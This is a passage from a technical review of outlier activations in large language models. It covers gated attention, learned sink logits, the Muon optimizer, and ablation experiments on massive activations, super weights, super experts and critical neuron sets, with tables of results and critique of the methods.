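If heads use sinks to do nothing, a model with another way to do nothing shouldn't need sinks. In an early example, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 such an alternative by adding a learned key and value to every head.

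Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a different method at a much larger scale. They multiplied the output $Y$ of each attention head by a gate computed from the current token's normalized state $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. A gate near zero silences the head. They compared several versions in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

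| Gate | Mean largest activation | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per output number | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

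The activation column averages the largest value in each layer. The attention column gives the average share of attention on the first token. It is not comparable to the 46.0% in the 7-billion-parameter runs, which was a share of heads.

The last row supports the do-nothing explanation. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't turn off a head's output, and the sink remains almost as strong as without a gate. The gate on the value vectors again affects the two phenomena differently, removing most of the massive activations but leaving much of the sink.

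In a separate test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, gating also kept training stable at a learning rate that made the ungated version fail. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on the long-text benchmark RULER, against 31.7 for the ungated one.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) found that the same gate also weakens the gradients that reach the first token through its value. Part of the improvement could therefore come from reducing the gradient concentration that Chen and colleagues described.

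The effect isn't guaranteed in every model. He et al. tested an older form of gated attention, and its kurtosis rose from 4.5 to 28.8 when they trained without dropout. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the published effect of gating in models with about one million parameters, though results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones.

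OpenAI's gpt-oss models use learned sink logits, the extra softmax term described earlier. Wang trained otherwise identical models with and without this term. At 350 million parameters, the standard model put 11% of its attention on the first token, while the model with sink logits put 0.7% there and 53% on the extra term. In gpt-oss-20b, the extra term takes between 34% and 48% of attention. These figures show that models with sink logits don't need the first token as a sink, but they don't establish that these models have no massive activations, since massive activations can occur without a first-token sink.

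### Other optimizers

Muon is the best-known alternative to Adam for training large models. It treats the running average of a weight matrix's gradients as a whole. If this average is $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of the separate directions, Muon's update is approximately

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,UV^\top$$

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, while Muon rescales the update matrix along its singular directions. Rotating the axes rotates Muon's update in the same way.

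*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts the same independence from the axes for Shampoo and plain gradient descent, but not for Lion or Adafactor. It also finds that Adam trains faster because it depends on the axes. A version of Adam with one shared step size needed about eight times as many steps to fit the training data. An optimizer that avoids outliers therefore needs another way to gain that speed, as Muon and SOAP appear to have.

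Some evidence suggests that this works in longer training. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on one trillion tokens in 2025, with an optimizer chosen to avoid preferred axes. The model did not develop the usual outliers.

Developers rarely use Muon for the whole model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that they still train the embeddings, the output matrix and scalar parameters with AdamW. The embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so some preference for particular dimensions could remain.

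### Models that use these designs

Several major open-weight models now use at least one design that could reduce outliers:

| Model | Developer | Relevant design |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Gated attention |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Gated attention in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Learned sink logits |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | MuonClip, a variant of Muon |
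| GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Muon |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Muon |

Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next adopted gating, and Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the models trained with Muon, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) notes that developers have used Muon and its variants for frontier models.

A model that uses one of these designs may still have outliers. Moonshot AI published benchmark scores for Kimi K3 but no measurements of sinks, according to Rizwan and colleagues. Muon is attractive mainly for its speed, reportedly reaching the same loss as AdamW in about half as many steps. Researchers have to measure whether it also prevented massive activations in a particular model.

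### Why existing models may still need their outliers

These experiments do not by themselves establish that outliers are unnecessary and therefore safe to remove. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making networks easier to quantize, comes close to arguing that they are. It notes that rotating Adam's axes eliminates outliers without hurting performance, and concludes that extreme magnitudes are mostly "optimization artifacts rather than functionally necessary features".

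It is reasonable to conclude that language modelling in general does not require activations in the thousands, since the sandwich model had a perplexity of 9.8 without them. But a trained model may still depend on its own outliers. LLaMA2-7B collapses when four values are set to zero, because training fitted its other weights to those values. The sandwich model's heads learned to work with smaller values during training.

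The BERT experiments show how much this dependence can vary. The two models with different separators started from the same weights and reached almost the same accuracy, but removing one outlier dimension lowered accuracy by 12.7 points in one and 31.8 in the other. A model's overall performance doesn't predict how much accuracy it will lose when an outlier dimension is removed, and neither does the success of an outlier-free model.

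BERT can adapt to losing its outliers, but only if training continues afterward. Puccetti and colleagues note that it recovers fully if the outliers are removed before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. When they removed both outlier dimensions after fine-tuning, accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%.

Further training may also restore the outlier. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that produce the largest activation in their 51-million-parameter model and then resumed training with the same recipe, the activation grew back.

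## What breaks when outlier activations are removed

Researchers have removed outliers from more than two dozen finished models, with results that range from complete collapse to no measurable change.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues began these experiments in 2021. They set an outlier dimension's scale and bias to zero in all layers at once, which changes 24 numbers in a 12-layer model and erases the dimension for every token. They then measured the model's loss when filling in hidden words in Wikipedia text. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 2.3 means ten times the perplexity.

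| Model | Intact | Most damaging outlier removed | All outliers removed | As many random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.87 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |

RoBERTa is the only model that collapses after losing a single dimension, if collapse means a tenfold rise in perplexity. Its perplexity rises about 26 times. Without both of its outlier dimensions, it described the film *Ghostbusters* as a blend of comedy, "dinner" and horror, where the intact model had predicted "action".

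Each of BERT-base's two outlier dimensions can partly compensate for the loss of the other, but whether it does depends on the task. Removing dimension 308 adds 1.02 to the loss and removing 381 adds 0.14, but removing both adds 2.23, almost twice the sum. The effect is larger on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, where removing them separately lowers the score by 0.6 and 3.4 points and removing both lowers it by 20.8. On other tasks, one dimension matters far more than the other. Removing 308 lowers the score on a sentence-similarity test by 23.4 points, compared with 4.4 for 381. On a grammar test, removing 381 lowers the score by 22.2 points, compared with 2.2 for 308.

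When Kovaleva and colleagues removed weights in the two outlier dimensions of BERT-base, the loss rose to 4.53. Removing the same number of weights by taking the largest biases and their scales raised it to only 3.42, so size alone does not explain the damage. Removing the outliers from just the last layer had little effect. The damage seems to require large weights in the same dimension through many layers.

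Removing both dimensions before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points per task. However, this doesn't show that the model already had a backup for them. Kovaleva and colleagues expected a strong recovery, because even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

In a larger GPT-2 model, zeroing the feed-forward blocks' output weights for one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing the same for six dimensions multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

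### Replacing massive activations with zero or their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues made a much smaller change in LLaMA2, overwriting the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the computation run normally. Perplexity here is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is the average over the five question-answering tests.

| Replacement | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
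|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

When Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-7B, they measured a perplexity of 8,977 instead of infinity, which is still a collapse.

In the 13B model, removing two activation values at one layer causes collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether removing only one would be enough.

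Sun, Chen and colleagues computed the averages from 100 texts in a separate dataset, so the averages contain no information about the text the model is processing. Yet they work almost as well as the original values. The model needs a constant in these positions and can't recreate it once it is removed. The damage is severe, but a program could in principle repair it by storing a few averages and writing them back.

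The average that replaces a massive activation has to come from tokens that also have massive activations, though. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the two massive activations in dimension 1415 or 2533 add less than 1 to that dimension's average over all tokens, so replacing them with this average would be almost the same as replacing them with zero. Owen and colleagues used separate averages for the first token and for later tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a separate average for every token position.

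### Why some models survive

Owen and colleagues ran the same test on all 17 models in which they found massive activations. The table gives each model's normalization type and its WikiText perplexity on texts that start with the beginning-of-sequence token.

| Model | Normalization | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | RMSNorm | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | RMSNorm | 4.99 | 26 million |
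| LLaMA-3.2-3B | RMSNorm | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | LayerNorm | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | RMSNorm | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | RMSNorm | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | RMSNorm | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | LayerNorm | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMSNorm | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMSNorm | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | LayerNorm | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | RMSNorm | 9.79 | 10.21 |
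| Phi-4 | RMSNorm | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | RMSNorm | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | LayerNorm | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the outlier activations to zero raises perplexity to at least ten times its original value in nine of the 17 models and changes it by 11% or less in the other eight. Replacing them with their mean barely changes perplexity in any of the models. Without the beginning-of-sequence token, mean replacement works slightly less well in two Gemma 3 models. In the 4B version, for example, perplexity rises from 8.47 to 9.00.

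Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to predict which models would collapse. They noticed only a weak pattern, that models whose massive activations rise suddenly and then stay level tend to degrade more.

This pattern may arise because the test doesn't fully remove massive activations in the other models. It sets them to zero once, where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, a single block produces them, so they don't return. But they grow gradually in OPT and Phi-2, and in several steps in Falcon-2-11B, so later layers could replace what the test removed. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* provides some support for this. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where massive activations form in stages, removing one stage only partly reversed the compression of the hidden states, while removing all of them reversed it completely.

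Gemma-2-9B may be another case of incomplete removal. Zeroing its massive activations raises perplexity only to 7.09, but leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token, which prevents them from forming, raises it to 122.60. But leaving out the token also changes the input in other ways, so the massive activations may not account for the whole difference. A model whose perplexity stays low after zeroing may have a substitute for its massive activations, or it may have regrown them.

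### Clamping whole dimensions at every layer

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, prevented regrowth by holding the three dimensions with the largest massive activations at zero, or at their median for that layer, at every layer and for every token. In a 128-token text, this overwrites more than 12,000 values in Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Attention on first token | Loss | Rise in perplexity |
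|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 | About 90 times |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 | About 330 times |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 | About 54,000 times |

Clamping random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18, or about 20% in perplexity. The sample of eight texts is too small for precise figures, but the effects are so large that a bigger sample is unlikely to reverse them.

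Li concludes that the massive-activation dimensions are a single point of failure in Llama-class models, and that models with LayerNorm have "no comparably fragile channel". The attention figures support a difference between the models, because Llama-3-8B's attention sink depends on these three dimensions, while GPT-2 and Pythia can form theirs without them.

But the loss figures contradict the broader claim. GPT-2 and Pythia keep their sinks and still become useless as language models, which Li acknowledges when he calls the clamping "equally destructive functionally" for them. Llama-3-8B does fare worst. Its loss of 14.1 is higher than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary, whereas the other two models stay below their uniform-guessing loss of 10.8. That difference doesn't make the LayerNorm models safe to compress without regard to outliers.

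The 17-model comparison also suggests that normalization type alone doesn't determine whether a model breaks. OLMo-7B-0724 uses LayerNorm and collapses when its massive activations are set to zero, while Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B use RMSNorm and hardly change.

Li calls the effect on Llama-3-8B surgical because the average attention that tokens pay to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed. The entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, suggests otherwise. It rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats. In a 128-token text, a token at position $i$ can see $i$ tokens, so perfectly even attention would have an average entropy of

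$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\log i \approx 3.88$$

and would give the first token an average share of

$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\frac{1}{i} \approx 0.042$$

The measured values, 3.84 and 0.049, are very close to what evenly spread attention would produce. Such attention would also put about 0.042 on the token itself and 0.035 on the previous token, and the measured averages are 0.044 and 0.040. These last two averages would therefore have looked stable even if the heads had lost nearly all ability to select tokens. The clamping seems to have removed much more than the sink, which would help explain the very large loss.

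The GPT-2 results are harder to reconcile. Setting its massive activations to zero once raises perplexity by 0.5%, while clamping the dimensions at every layer and token raises it about 90-fold. The difference could arise because the activations regrow after being zeroed once. Alternatively, GPT-2 may use these dimensions mainly at ordinary tokens, so that clamping removes outlier features as well as massive activations. Clamping the dimensions at every layer but only at the first token could separate the two explanations. If GPT-2 still worked, the damage in Li's experiment must have come from the other tokens.

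In a similar test on Gemma-2-27B, the damage came from the first token instead. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed one direction of the hidden state, which the researchers were studying for an unrelated reason, and perplexity rose 15.4 times. Leaving the first token unchanged restored most of the model's behaviour. Sparing every token whose hidden state had an unusually large norm worked less well, leaving perplexity at 2.61 times its original level. Removing a direction from all tokens can therefore damage the first token's state, and researchers can mistake the result for evidence about the direction they were studying.

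How much an outlier matters also depends on the task. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found one massive-activation dimension in each Gemma model it examined. Zeroing that dimension did not change the results of experiments that steer how the models handle negation. The experiments tested only one ability, so they don't show that the models could do without the dimension.

Removing less extreme outliers usually does less damage. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced outlier channels in different parts of a model, which raised its perplexity from 7.83 to as much as 61.94. Replacing random channels mostly did much less harm. But in the query, key and value matrices, replacing outlier channels raised perplexity less (to 10.97) than replacing as many random channels (to 14.04). Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing last-layer outlier dimensions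 greatly changes a model's predictions, while zeroing a similar number of random dimensions never changes accuracy by more than 0.1%.

### Is zero a fair replacement?

*Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero can be a highly unusual value for a component, so zeroing it can itself send a strong signal to later parts of the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes the same objection. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb later components that matter.

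The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more when a component's usual value is far from zero, and massive activations are the extreme case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on small groups of units. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

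The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues gives a rough idea of how extreme. If a component has the values $a$ and $a'$ on two matched prompts, replacing it with a value $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \quad \Delta = a' - a$$

Doses are scaled so that the activation's natural values on the two prompts are 1 and −1. Suppose those values differ by one standard deviation and are centered on the average. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so setting it to zero is a dose of about 36. The median-sized activation that Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so setting it to zero is a dose of 1.3. Ahmad and colleagues found that the effect of an intervention is roughly linear only between −1 and 1, so results from a dose of 36 may not reflect how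 the model normally operates.

The control experiments don't match the size of the change. Zeroing four median-sized values changes each by about 0.2, whereas zeroing the massive activations changes the largest by more than 2,500. The control shows that the number of altered values doesn't explain the damage, but it doesn't test whether the size of the change does. A better control would change four ordinary values by equally large amounts, which would probably do serious damage too.

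Mean ablation has the opposite limitation. It preserves the constant and removes only the variation between texts, so it can't reveal whether the model needs the constant. The same is true of optimal ablation, a method in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that replaces a component with the constant that does the least harm. If $L$ is the intact model's loss and $L(c)$ its loss when the component is fixed at $c$, then

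$$\min_c L(c) - L \;\le\; L(\mu) - L$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. Perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, rises only from 7.85 to 7.86 when Sun, Chen and colleagues use the mean in LLaMA2-7B, so the right side is about 0.001. By this measure, the massive activations are almost worthless, even though the model collapses without them. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the constant, while mean and optimal ablation test whether it needs anything more.

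Neither method shows how much of the constant the model needs. RMSNorm suggests that it may need very little. Take the first token in LLaMA2-7B, with its two massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547, and assume as before that its other values have a combined length of 38.4. The table shows how the larger massive activation would reach the next block if both shrank in proportion:

| Size of the massive activations | Larger value after RMSNorm |
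|---|---|
| 100% | 55 |
| 10% | 55 |
| 1% | 34 |
| 0% | 0 |

Shrinking the massive activations by 90% would thus hardly change what the next block receives. The same state already occurs at the first full stop, where the values are less than a third as large. Most of the damage should appear only when the massive activations shrink to around the length of everything else. Some harm may occur earlier near the end of the model, where the step-down block would subtract a full-sized value from a much smaller one. Gradually reducing the massive activations in a real model would test this prediction.

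Shi and colleagues report a similar contrast for attention sinks, finding that complete removal, unlike moderate weakening, consistently lowers performance.

Setting a massive activation to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which is a serious problem for studying what the activation contributes to normal processing. It matters less for testing whether the model can survive losing the activation, because real faults can also produce such states. The test's relevance then depends mainly on whether a real fault could remove the activation. Deleting some of the stored weights that produce it can remove it, and Oh and colleagues found that this disrupts Llama models about as badly as zeroing the activations directly.

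## Single weights and experts that a model cannot lose

Zeroing a weight changes the model until someone restores it, whereas zeroing an activation has to be repeated for every text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2-7B, left the model unable to write coherent text.

### How one weight creates a massive activation

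Yu and colleagues call such a parameter a super weight. In every model they examined, the super weights were in the down matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in an early layer. The block's output in any dimension is a sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by a weight from this matrix.

For most tokens and dimensions, this sum contains thousands of small terms. At the first token, however, one neuron in the step-up block has a very large value. If the weight connecting this neuron to a given dimension is also large, their product outweighs all the other terms and becomes the massive activation.

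A super weight doesn't have to be the largest weight in the model, because its effect depends on the neuron it multiplies. A weight of 2 on a neuron with a value of 600 adds 1,200 to the output, while a weight of 5 on a neuron with a value of 0.1 adds only 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) Yu and colleagues compared the super weight in Llama-7B with the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight itself:

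| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Random guessing would average about 29% on these tests, so the damaged model keeps a little ability on multiple-choice questions. But its score fell from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, where it has to supply the last word of a passage without any options.

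The row of a super weight determines which dimension receives the massive activation. The super weight is in row 2533 in LLaMA2-7B and row 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. Both are among the massive-activation dimensions that Sun, Chen and colleagues had found earlier. LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations in dimension 1415, for which Yu and colleagues list no super weight. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports two super weights, in rows 1415 and 2533, in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image-and-text model descended from LLaMA2-7B. Both multiply the output of the same neuron. This supports the view that a single neuron produces both massive activations, which would explain the fixed ratio between them.

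Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini has six, but they belong to only two neurons, both of which feed the same three dimensions. Instruction tuning did not move the super weights in the Mistral and LLaMA2 models they checked.

### What the model loses

Removing the super weight in Llama-7B reduced the massive activation by 75%. The earlier RMSNorm calculation suggested that a model could tolerate such a reduction, but it assumed that all massive activations shrink in proportion, whereas removing one weight affects only one dimension. Suppose that the larger of the two values at LLaMA2-7B's first token fell by 75%, from 2,622 to 655, while the other stayed at 1,547. After normalization, their magnitudes would be 25 and 59 instead of 55 and 32.5. The first token would still have a constant key, but the key would point in a direction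 that did not occur in training.

When Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation but not the weight, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because their table gives the repaired model the same scores as the intact model on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, to the hundredth of a point. This looks like a copying error, since the repaired model has a perplexity of 721. On the other five tests, it regained about 31% of the lost accuracy.

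The rest of the damage must have another cause. Yu and colleagues point out that the super weight contributes to the same dimension at every token, but their repair restores only the massive activation. Any further massive activations in the text, for example at a full stop, may still be missing after the repair. Replacing LLaMA2-7B's massive activations with their averages did no harm, because all the model's weights were intact and the other tokens kept their normal values.

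Without the super weight, the model shifts probability toward stopwords (very common words such as "the") and punctuation. Averaged over 500 prompts, Llama-7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, the full stop five times and the comma ten times. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely token was "the", at 9.0%. The damaged model seems to predict tokens by how common they are and largely ignore the text. That would also explain why its perplexity of 1,211 is far below the 32,000 of a uniform guess.

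A damaged model's longer outputs can be worse than a string of common words. Wesel (2025) asked Llama-7B for its favourite condiment in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on Ceramic's company blog. The intact model answered "mustard", and the damaged one produced a jumble of punctuation and characters from several scripts.

Yu and colleagues also enlarged super weights and found that a moderate increase slightly improved average accuracy in several models. The gains on any single test are too small to mean much. For example, Llama-7B rose from 70.0% to 71.1% on WinoGrande, which is about 14 more correct answers out of 1,267 questions.

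### Replications in ten models

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in ten models. For five of them they used super weights that Yu and colleagues had already identified, and all five collapsed:

| Model | Weights set to zero | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
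| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. But Mistral-7B was the only model that lost just one weight. The other four each lost several at once, so their results don't show that any one weight is a single point of failure. The clearest cases so far are therefore Mistral-7B and Llama-7B.

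OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can often pick the best of four fixed answers even when it can no longer write. Another possible reason is that the replication removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for this model.

Removing two weights had no measurable effect in the other five models: the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights don't make every language model fragile.

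That conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. In these five models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the down matrices, whereas Yu and colleagues had identified super weights by the extreme activations they produce. A weight's size is a poor indicator of its importance, since removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B lowered accuracy by less than one point. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix, noting that the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.20) exceed those in OLMo-1B (0.83) but can still be removed without harm.

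For Llama-3.2-1B, other evidence contradicts the null result. *Unveiling Super Experts* used activations to identify four super weights in this model, and removing them made its output repetitive and uninformative. Owen and colleagues had also found that Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapse when their massive activations are set to zero. Some stored weights must create those activations, so removing the right ones should do similar damage. Gemma-2-9B is the best candidate for a real exception, since it largely survived having its massive activations set to zero.

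### Training super weights alone

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might seem an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B, with ARC-Easy as the task:

| Trained part of the model | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.59% |
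| Random weights in the down matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank correction to the down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training 100 to 8,192 super weights reduced accuracy to chance, including in OLMo-7B. Training the same number of random weights improved accuracy, but Subramanian and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

Their paper is inconsistent about which weights they trained. It describes them in one passage as the largest in the model and in another as the super weights that Yu and colleagues identified. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so the second description can't be true of all 4,096 weights, most of which were probably just large.

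Subramanian and colleagues attribute the failure to large, uncoordinated changes, because more than a third of the trained weights changed by over 10%. But the random weights probably changed by a larger percentage. Training took about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, and Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight could move by much more than 0.04. That is a fifth of the average large weight (0.206) but several times the size of a typical neighbour, which is about 58 times smaller than the average large weight.

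A better explanation may be that some of the large weights multiply very active neurons. Changing a weight by 0.04 changes the output by 24 if the neuron's value is 600, but by only 0.004 if the value is 0.1. Adjusting a weight that multiplies a very active neuron is risky for the same reason as removing it.

### Super experts

In the mixture-of-experts models that *Unveiling Super Experts* examined, a handful of experts produce the massive activations. A super expert must be in a layer where massive activations form. Its largest output must also exceed those of 99.5% of all experts and be more than a tenth of the largest expert output in the model.

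The researchers removed these experts by skipping them whenever the router, which assigns tokens to experts, selected them:

| Model | Super experts | Nine general tests | Five reasoning and coding tests | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | – | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | – | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 69.4% → 4.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
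| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | – | 75.6% → 1.8% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B ran the reasoning tests in its thinking mode, writing long chains of reasoning before answering. Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts hardly changed any of the averages.

Whether these models collapse depends on the measure. Perplexity rises less than tenfold in all four, and scores on the general tests stay well above the 31% or so expected from guessing. But DeepSeek-R1's score on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark falls from 97.6% to 4.0%, even though its perplexity rises by only about half. A perplexity test always gives the model correct text to continue, whereas in a long answer the model continues its own text, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Without their super experts, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length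 limit.

The table shows the effect of removing a single expert only for Mixtral, whose experts are large, with more than a hundred million weights each. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, so one would expect them to matter more than other experts.

Ali and colleagues tested experts separately in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing one of its 1,664 routed experts lowered average accuracy on nine tests by 5.17 points, and removing two lowered it by 8.86 points. The intact model scores 67.15% and guessing would score about 41%, so removing two experts eliminates about a third of the model's margin over guessing. That is a large effect for so small a part of the model, though accuracy stays well above guessing.

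On the seven tests that both papers use, *Unveiling Super Experts* reports a larger average loss for the same model, about 15 points. The difference could come from what the layer computes in place of a missing expert. Ali and colleagues found that when many experts are missing, the choice of whether to rescale the remaining experts' contributions can change accuracy by up to 8.5 points.

OLMoE lost only 0.17 points in the same kind of test, but by the standard definition neither it nor Moonlight has any super experts.

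Super experts are easy to remove by accident because some of them process few tokens. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* that the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each of its three super experts between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of the tokens. A developer who shrinks the model by deleting the least-used experts may therefore delete a super expert.

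Aleksandrov and colleagues showed this after adding 200 learned vectors to the model's input to adapt it for labeling online comments. When they removed the least-used half of the experts in every layer, more than 3,000 in total and including all three super experts, the model gave no readable answers. When they removed the same number but kept those three, its F1 score on this task (which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.803, compared with 0.816 for the intact model.

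There is little evidence about single weights in mixture-of-experts models. *Unveiling Super Experts* identified one super weight in each of the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and all three feed the same dimension. Removing all three together made the output repetitive, but the paper gives only sample answers, without scores, and doesn't report the effect of removing just one. The other two might partly compensate for a missing one, because the experts build up the massive activation in stages.

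### Critical neuron sets

Removing any one of the four neurons that Qin and colleagues identified in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct does little harm, but removing all four destroys the model. The team found similar sets in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the set has three neurons. When asked for the capital of France, the model still gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with the first neuron removed and 46% with the first two removed. With all three removed, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

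The sets range from three neurons in Gemma-7B to 28 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but these figures are upper limits. Qin and colleagues ranked the neurons by how strongly they respond to noise in the input, then removed them in that order until perplexity had risen tenfold. A neuron that contributes nothing is still included in the set if it ranks above one that matters. Only a test of every combination, like the one on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, can show that the whole set is necessary.

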